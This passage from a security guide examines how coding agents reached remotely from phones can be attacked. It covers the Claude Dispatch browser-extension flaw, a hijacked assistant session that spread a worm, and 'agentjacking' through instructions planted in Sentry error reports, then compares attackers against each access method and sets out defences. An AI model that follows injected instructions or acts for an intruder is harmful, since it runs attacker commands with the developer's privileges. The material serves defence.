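Anthropic's website, claude.ai, displayed no link to Dispatch, but anyone signed in to the site could reach it. The flaw was that Claude Desktop treated an instruction from the user's signed-in web page as coming from the user. A browser extension that could run its own code on claude.ai could therefore send instructions as if the user had typed them.

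In Weizman's test, the extension got Claude to install a software package, which then opened the computer's Calculator app. Claude asked for permission before acting, but the prompts appeared in the web page, so the extension approved them without anyone touching the computer. Calculator was a harmless stand-in, and a real attacker could have run any program that Claude had permission to run.

The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) says the attack required the victim to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on, and the computer to be awake with the app open. The extension could be malicious from the start, or a legitimate one with a security flaw or a compromised update. The researchers reported no real attacks.

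According to Weizman, the extension and the agent didn't need to be on the same computer, because Dispatch connects devices. An extension on someone's home computer could run commands on their work laptop if both used the same Claude account. Forever had seen personal Claude accounts with this connection turned on at its customers' workplaces. An attack across devices is plausible given how Dispatch works, but the published test used only one computer.

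An extension with this much access to claude.ai is already a serious problem because it can read the user's conversations. Browsers normally keep extensions away from the rest of the computer, but Dispatch removed that protection, and no browser flaw was needed. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session doesn't show that the user authorised a command on their own machine. The test supports this because the login was genuine but the user hadn't asked for anything.

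Forever reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate, having already found the problem internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, they said attackers could still exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's documentation gives no sign that the retirement happened. At the end of October, its help page said that Dispatch was closed to new users but that existing users "can keep using it for now". The page mentioned neither the flaw nor a retirement. The release notes had no entry about a retirement by late November, and Anthropic's guide still described Dispatch as a working feature on 2 December. Anthropic may have changed Dispatch without announcing it or updating its documentation. Until Anthropic confirms a change,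 people who still have the feature would be safer turning it off.

Weizman also says extensions can carry out the same attack through Cowork sessions and Claude Code's Remote Control. The claim is plausible because Remote Control lets a web page steer Claude Code on the user's computer, but Forever's post doesn't include a test of either feature. Forever has a commercial interest in its broader warning that companies should treat control of extensions and agents as part of the security they already buy for their computers. Other research suggests the problem isn't limited to Dispatch. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that a single extension could take over AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude.

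Home-made setups with a web interface have a similar weakness. An extension that can read and change every website can usually do the same to an agent's dashboard, whether the dashboard is on localhost or behind a tunnel. A strong password doesn't help once the owner has logged in. Neither does end-to-end encryption, because the web page has to decrypt the conversation to display it. The University of Toronto's advice to open OpenClaw's dashboard in a separate browser profile would help too, as long as that profile has no extensions.

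### A hijacked session at a software company

The clearest published example of the damage is a case from Mandiant's September 2026 report, which The Hacker News summarises in *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026). An attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant at an unnamed company that sells software over the internet.

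The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker then used the developer's session to install an infostealer through a poisoned PyPI package, and also stole GitHub OAuth tokens, which let a program use a GitHub account without its password.

Next, the attacker released the Shai-Hulud worm in about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm stole the company's product source code and the secrets stored with it. The attacker also poisoned a package published under the company's official name. Another employee installed the poisoned package, which caused a second infection.

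Mandiant doesn't say in its public account when this happened or how the attacker got into the session. The attacker could have used a stolen login, a malicious editor extension or a remote connection. The poisoned recommendation might have been part of the takeover or a result of it. The case shows how much damage a hijacked session can do, but it isn't evidence that remote access to coding agents has led to such an attack.

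It is also hard to tell how much of the damage depended on the session. Once the attacker had the GitHub tokens, they may have been able to reach many of the repositories without the assistant. If so, closing the session after the theft would not have stopped the worm. The second infection did not depend on the first developer's session, because the other employee trusted a package with the company's name on it.

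Mandiant recommends checking any package an AI suggests against a list of approved software and verifying its checksum, which shows whether the file has changed. It also advises companies to fetch packages through an internal repository and to keep API keys and long-lived tokens where extensions can't reach them directly. The last measure is the easiest for a developer working alone. None of these measures would keep an intruder out of a session, but they would limit the packages the intruder could install and the credentials they could steal.

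### Prompt injection needs no connection

Prompt injection lets an attacker steer an agent without getting into its session, even if the agent runs on a laptop with no tunnel, phone client or open port.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test by Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents. Tenet hid instructions in error reports sent to Sentry, a service many developers use to track software faults. Websites that use Sentry must accept error reports from visitors' browsers, so an outsider can submit false ones. When a developer asked an agent to fix recent errors, the agent read the planted report and could end up running the attacker's commands with the developer's privileges.

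Tenet said it had confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, with an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the commands even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations to which an outsider could send false reports. Some of them may not let an agent read the reports, so the number at risk could be lower.

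An attacker who has taken over the session has more control than one who uses prompt injection. Someone using prompt injection has to wait for the agent to read the injected text, and the model may recognise it as an attack. They also can't answer a permission prompt, and they usually can't see the agent's replies unless they get the agent to send them out. An intruder in the session can read each reply, try again after a refusal and approve the agent's requests. The agent also receives the intruder's instructions as if the user had sent them, so training a model to distrust text from web pages or bug reports doesn't protect against them.

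A strong login, careful pairing of devices and end-to-end encryption can keep an intruder out of a session, but they don't stop the agent from following malicious instructions planted in an error report. A sandbox helps against both attacks because it limits what the agent's commands can reach, wherever the instructions came from.

Prompt injection and session takeover can also lead to each other. An injected instruction might get an agent to add the attacker's device or open a tunnel, if its permissions allow, and the attacker could then take full control of the session. An intruder who expects to lose access could plant instructions in a project file for the agent to read later. Shutting out the intruder wouldn't remove those instructions, so the owner would also have to check the project for changes before restarting the agent.

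## Comparing the ways to reach an agent

Each way of reaching an agent from a phone stops some attackers but not others. A private network hides the laptop from internet scanners but does not stop someone who finds the developer's phone unlocked. The best choice depends on which attackers the developer is likely to face and how much damage each could do.

### What each attacker would gain

The table describes setups with up-to-date software, a working login and an agent that runs on the developer's laptop without a sandbox. "Control" means the attacker can instruct the agent and answer its permission prompts. The last column covers the account each method depends on, such as an account with the tunnel company, the chat app or the agent's maker.

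| Way in | Internet scanner | Malicious web page | Unlocked phone | Compromised relay or provider | Malicious update | Stolen account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSH over a private network | Nothing | Nothing | A full terminal | Could add a device, but still needs the SSH login | A full terminal | Could add a device, but still needs the SSH login |
| Web interface behind a public tunnel | The login page | Control, if the server has a flaw | Control | Can read traffic and steal the token | Control | Can show visitors a fake login page |
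| Unofficial client with an encrypted relay | Nothing on the laptop | Little, unless the web version has a flaw | Control | Timing and sizes; can block messages | Control | Often no account, but a stolen pairing secret gives control |
| Chat bridge | Nothing, with long polling | Control, if the bridge's gateway has a flaw | Instructs the agent as the owner | Can forge the owner's messages | Control | Instructs the agent as the owner |
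| Maker's remote feature | Nothing | Little, but a browser extension may get control | Control | Can read the session and could probably send instructions | Control | Control, unless the maker also checks the device |

A malicious update would be equally harmful with any of these methods, so they differ mainly in how many suppliers the owner has to trust. The agent maker's own feature adds the fewest, because the company behind the phone app also supplies the agent and could already do harm by updating the agent. SSH adds the supplier of a terminal app and usually that of a private-network program. An unofficial client adds at least its own developers.

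A thief with an unlocked phone gains the most access through SSH, which provides a full terminal, and less through Claude Code's Remote Control. At the laptop, a line that starts with an exclamation mark runs directly in the shell, but Anthropic says the same line sent from a phone goes to Claude as an ordinary message. The thief therefore has to work within Claude Code's rules, though they can approve any prompt that appears.

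With some unofficial clients, a thief doesn't need to unlock the phone. Sesh advertises approving an agent's requests from the iPhone's lock screen. A thief could answer prompts there but presumably couldn't send instructions, which limits the harm. Happier's *How to approve Claude permissions from your phone* describes notifications with Allow and Deny buttons. When Claude has finished a plan, Happier can also let the user approve it and bypass all later permissions, a mode that users can't select in Anthropic's own app.

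A malicious web page is most dangerous to a control server that answers web requests. The gateway behind an OpenClaw chat bridge is one such server, so even owners who used only Telegram were exposed to ClawJacked. Remote Control opens no such server on the laptop, but the Claude Dispatch flaw let a browser extension send commands through a signed-in page.

The encrypted relay protects best against a dishonest provider. The agent's maker can read the session, but it usually runs the model too, so it already receives most of the conversation. Remote control can still send the maker more data. For example, Claude Code shows the project's uncommitted changes on a connected phone, and these may include files the model never read.

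### How Remote Control connects and what it permits

The user can turn on Remote Control in a running session or start a server that waits for requests. In both cases, Claude Code registers with Anthropic over HTTPS and keeps checking for work. When a phone connects, Anthropic's servers pass messages to the laptop through a connection the laptop opened, so the laptop never opens a port to the internet and the home router needs no forwarding rule. Instructions from the phone still reach the shell, but Anthropic's servers check who sent them, and the owner doesn't have to run a login page.

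Besides the short-lived credentials for the connection, Anthropic issues long-lived tokens for scripts. These only allow requests to the model, so a thief could use one to exhaust the plan's allowance but not to open a Remote Control session. A downloaded project can't turn the feature on either, because Claude Code ignores project settings that would connect every session automatically. It does accept project settings that turn automatic connection off.

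A user can switch a session between Manual, Accept edits and Plan from the phone, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but can't select Auto or Bypass. An intruder with access to the phone therefore can't turn off all the prompts, but they can switch from Manual to Accept edits and answer the prompts that remain.

This restriction doesn't lower the mode of a session that is already running. A session that started in auto mode, the default in the terminal, stays in it when a phone connects. The phone shows the current mode unless someone switches to Bypass at the terminal. Claude Code never reports Bypass, so the phone keeps showing the previous mode, and an owner who checks it could wrongly believe that the session still asks before acting. It is safer to choose the mode at the computer before leaving.

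Remote Control doesn't add a sandbox. In May, the server had a sandbox option that was off by default, according to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*. The owner now turns sandboxing on in a settings file. Claude Code won't start if someone gives the server an option that might change what its sessions can do but that they wouldn't inherit. This keeps the owner from relying on a restriction that never took effect.

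Even with the sandbox on, Anthropic's default settings let Claude retry a command outside it with approval, which someone holding the phone could give. Strict sandbox mode removes the retry. The sandbox covers shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools follow separate rules, which let a person approve changes to Claude's own settings folder. An optional setting that blocks writes outside the project also stops these tools from changing settings files in any mode. An owner needs both restrictions to keep a phone thief from getting around the sandbox.

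Anyone who has the phone can also list and change some settings with the /config command, so the owner should check that list before relying on any setting to restrict them.

### Trusted Devices and the 18-hour limit

Anyone who can sign in to the owner's Claude account can steer a connected session unless Trusted Devices is on. In its June release notes, Anthropic mentioned the feature only for Team and Enterprise plans, but by late November individual subscribers could turn it on in their account settings. It was still in beta and off by default.

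When Trusted Devices is on, each browser, phone or desktop app needs its own credential, which it can get only shortly after a full sign-in. A stolen session token should therefore not be enough to get access from another computer. A thief who can complete a full sign-in could presumably enrol their own device, so the owner still has to protect the password, the email account and any second factor.

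The sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old. After that, the owner confirms their presence with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. If they do this at 8 a.m. and someone steals the unlocked phone at noon, the thief has 14 hours before the next check. Trusted Devices therefore protects much better against remote account theft than against theft of a phone in use.

When an administrator turns the feature on for an organisation, sessions already running don't get it. Anthropic doesn't say whether individual accounts work the same way, so restarting open sessions is a sensible precaution.

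### Codex, Copilot and Cursor

OpenAI's equivalent also uses a relay, which lets the phone reach the computer without exposing the computer directly to the public internet. OpenAI says files, credentials and permissions stay on the computer. Terminal output and screenshots still travel to the phone, so a password that appears in either can leave the computer.

According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Codex Remote became generally available on all ChatGPT plans on 25 June 2026 and uses a QR code to pair a phone with a Mac or Windows computer. If every phone has to scan a code displayed by the computer, a stolen ChatGPT password alone shouldn't be enough to control the computer. But OpenAI announced in May that the relay kept session state in sync wherever the user was signed in, so a thief might still be able to read that state.

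Codex Remote also appears to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. The requirement makes account theft harder, but it can also keep the account's owner from using the feature. In *Unable to Enable MFA (TOTP and SMS Both Fail)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reports paying for ChatGPT Plus to use Codex Remote and then being unable to set up multi-factor authentication with any of three authenticator apps or by text message.

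GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has a similar feature. GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview* (2026) explains that Copilot sends session activity to GitHub as it happens, and that only the user who started a session can see it. Someone who steals that user's GitHub account might therefore reach both the stored code and the agent working on it. According to GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available on mobile, web* (2026), the feature became generally available in May, with an option that helps keep the computer awake during long jobs.

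Cursor lets its phone app steer an agent on the user's computer, but it also offers cloud agents that run in isolated virtual machines. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, which restrict network access by default and let the agent push code only to its current branch. Someone who stole the account could still damage the project through a cloud session but could not reach the laptop's files. However, the developer has to put the code in the cloud first, and work that needs a local program or device may be impossible there.

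### One account or several parts to maintain

The main argument for using a remote feature built by the agent's maker is that the owner has much less to get wrong, with no port to close, no default secret to replace and no proxy setting that makes strangers' connections look local. Several of the worst flaws in home-made setups came from these three things. The maker can also fix the relay directly, and fixes for the laptop arrive with the agent's normal updates.

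The argument against Remote Control is that someone who steals the user's Claude login could also get into the computer. People use the same Claude account for ordinary chats, often in browsers on several computers, and an infostealer on any of them might capture the login. Someone who reaches the agent over SSH can keep Remote Control off, so a stolen Claude account won't give access to the computer that way. Anthropic has a setting that disables the feature entirely.

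The account has also become more powerful as the feature has improved. At launch, a computer could run only one remote session at a time, according to *Claude Code Remote Control* (Willison, 2026). By September, server mode allowed 32 at once by default. In *Claude Code Remote Control Server*, Lhotka (2026) describes how a Windows update restarted an office computer overnight and ended every session, with no way to start new ones from a hotel room. Lhotka then set up a server that lets devices signed in to the account start new sessions whenever it is running.

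A thief with access to Lhotka's account could do the same. If the owner connects individual sessions instead, the thief has to find one that is still open. The permanent server solves a real problem, but this risk is a good reason to turn on Trusted Devices and run the agent in a virtual machine.

Most home-made setups still depend on other companies. A public tunnel depends on the tunnel company's login, a chat bridge on the chat account, and a private network on whatever account admits new devices. The owner can choose and replace these companies, but has to protect each account and update each program. For someone with a normal subscription and no wish to maintain a server, the agent maker's remote control feature with Trusted Devices turned on is a better choice than a web interface behind a public tunnel. SSH over a private network is a strong alternative for people who already know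 how to manage keys.

Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P* describes an option for companies that can't use Remote Control because they get Claude through another provider. Claude Code runs on another machine over SSH, and the desktop app displays the session. The company can list the machines its employees may connect to. This setup provides Anthropic's interface without the open web server of many home-made setups, but doesn't provide the same phone access.

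### Limiting who can connect

A private network keeps out internet scanners and everyone else without an enrolled device. It doesn't protect against someone who gets hold of an enrolled phone, and it can give devices more access to one another than the owner needs. A good access rule might let the phone reach only the port it uses on the agent's machine. The agent's machine should not be able to start a connection to the laptop.

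Denicola chose convenience on this point. The agents run in a disposable virtual machine, but Denicola turned on Tailscale's SSH feature for every computer on the network. Denicola noted that this lets the agents fetch files from the client machines, so someone who controls an agent may be able to do so too. Turning the feature on only in the virtual machine would close that route. Denicola also turned off repeated authentication and device key expiry, so a lost device would keep its access until somebody removed it.

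A control server on a private network should still have its own login. Without one, OpenClaw's mistake with Tailscale identities (CVE-2026-32045) could let an enrolled device take actions that the owner meant to protect with a token.

A login page in front of a tunnel stops strangers before they reach the control server. It would have protected a Claude Code UI installation even when outsiders could forge that program's own login. Someone who steals the login for the page can still get in, and a malicious web page may be able to use a login already active in the owner's browser. The login page also doesn't stop the tunnel company from reading any traffic it decrypts. The owner should make sure that no other address bypasses the login page.

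### Limiting what an intruder reaches

HAPI's documentation says that HAPI doesn't sandbox the agent, so the agent can do whatever the user can. It suggests running the agent on a separate computer, in a container or under an account with fewer permissions. These measures limit the damage from prompt injection and from any attacker who gains control of the agent, but they don't make it harder for an attacker to get in.

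A separate user account is the simplest option. An agent running under it can't read the developer's SSH keys or browser profile if the file permissions are set correctly. The agent can still use the network, connect to services on the same computer and read any file that every account can read. An attacker who gets administrator rights can bypass the file permissions.

A container can hide even more of the laptop by giving the agent only the project folder. That protection disappears if the owner also shares the home folder or gives the agent control of Docker. ykdojo's *How to set up your spare Mac for Claude Code* points out that a container still runs on the main machine and sends its network traffic through it. The agent may therefore be able to reach the home router or another device on the private network. A network rule that admits the laptop usually can't distinguish its traffic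 from the container's, so it admits both.

A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a flaw in the laptop's operating system is less likely to let an attacker escape. An attacker can still get out through shared folders or network access. ykdojo uses a spare Mac, partly because containers can't run Mac-only apps. A spare machine keeps the agent apart from the developer's main files, but it helps much less if it is signed in to the same cloud and GitHub accounts.

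Claude Code's deny rules can add a smaller restriction by blocking matching actions in every permission mode, including Bypass. A deny rule is more dependable than an instruction in conversation, which Claude Code may lose when it shortens a long history. But the rule covers a command as written, and the agent might achieve the same thing with a different command, whereas a sandbox or container doesn't depend on recognising the command.

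If an intruder reaches the agent anyway, a GitHub token limited to one repository can't be used to access the others, and a short expiry limits how long a stolen token works. Until it expires, the intruder can do everything the token allows. They may also be able to renew it if they keep access to the session that requests new tokens.

### Lost phones, logs and idle servers

An owner who loses a phone needs to know how to revoke its access using another device. With Trusted Devices, removing the phone on Claude's account page cancels its credential immediately. An SSH user should remove the phone from the private network and delete its key from every server that accepts it. With a chat bridge, the owner ends the phone's session in the chat app and checks that nobody has used the bridge to enrol another device.

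Happy's shared secret made this harder, at least in April. With any setup, the owner should also check for changes the thief made before losing access.

Logs can show what an intruder did, but they don't prevent it. They are more useful when stored on a separate system, because someone with shell access to the laptop could alter any logs kept on it. Claude Code can send usage data to a separate system. In auto mode, its reviewing model blocks the agent from rewriting session transcripts by default, but an attacker with an SSH terminal could edit them without using the agent.

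Anthropic also gives companies access to session transcripts through its Compliance API. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that the API does not cover local configuration, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session) or the use of other companies' models. A company could therefore have a full transcript and not know that an intruder had installed a hook.

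Shutting down the control server and its tunnel when nobody needs them prevents new connections. A developer who uses remote access for two hours a day could keep them off for the other 22. This doesn't remove a backdoor or cancel a stolen API key. Stopping a Remote Control server makes its sessions unreachable from the phone, but for about four hours afterward the owner can restore them by running a command at the computer. Setting the server to start automatically after a reboot reduces this protection.

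### Moving a laptop from a public tunnel to a private network

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop under their normal account and reaches it from a phone through a password-protected web interface on a public tunnel. An .env file in the project folder contains a production key that can deploy code and read customer records.

The developer first installs a private-network program on the laptop and phone and makes the web interface listen only on the laptop's private address. An access rule lets the phone connect only to the interface's port. The developer then shuts down the tunnel, removes it from the laptop's startup programs and cancels its credentials. A scanner can no longer find the interface, and the tunnel company can no longer read the traffic. The developer should also change the password, because it passed through that company's servers.

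A thief with the unlocked phone can still tell the agent to read the key. A malicious web page might still reach the interface through the browser on the laptop, if the interface has a flaw like those in OpenClaw. The developer now also relies on the network company, and someone with access to the developer's account there could enrol another device, though they would still need the interface's password.

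Next, the developer moves the agent and web interface into a container and gives it only the project folder. They publish the web interface's port on the laptop's private address, because Docker's default would open it on every network the laptop joins. An intruder who controls the agent, or a malicious update to the agent or interface, can no longer read the developer's SSH keys, browser profile or other projects. The container doesn't limit a malicious update to the private-network program, which runs outside it.

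The production key is still in the project folder, so the container hasn't protected it. The developer moves deployment to a separate service, creates a new key there and revokes the old one because copies may survive in logs or backups. The developer then gives the agent a GitHub token that can propose changes to this project but can't alter the version that customers use.

| Attacker | Public tunnel | Private network | Container added | Key moved out |
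| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet scanner | Finds the login page | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Tunnel company, or a thief with its login | Could steal the password | No longer involved | No longer involved | No longer involved |
| Network company, or a thief with its login | Not involved | Could add a device, but needs the password | The same | The same |
| Web page that exploits a flaw | Laptop and key | Laptop and key | Project and key | Project |
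| Thief with the unlocked phone | Laptop and key | Laptop and key | Project and key | Project |
| Malicious update to the agent or web interface | Laptop and key | Laptop and key | Project and key | Project |
| Malicious update to the network program | Not involved | Laptop and key | Laptop and key | Laptop |
| Planted instructions that mislead the agent | Laptop and key | Laptop and key | Project and key | Project |

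The developer could also run Remote Control inside the container instead of the web interface. A malicious web page would then have no control server to attack, but someone who stole the developer's Claude account could reach the project unless the developer had turned on Trusted Devices.

In either version, someone who controls the agent can still have it write harmful code and propose it for release. If the developer deploys that code, it may use the production key or read customer records. The developer should review changes at the laptop and approve each deployment with something other than the phone, such as a hardware security key. Otherwise, someone who steals the phone can have the agent write the code and then release it.
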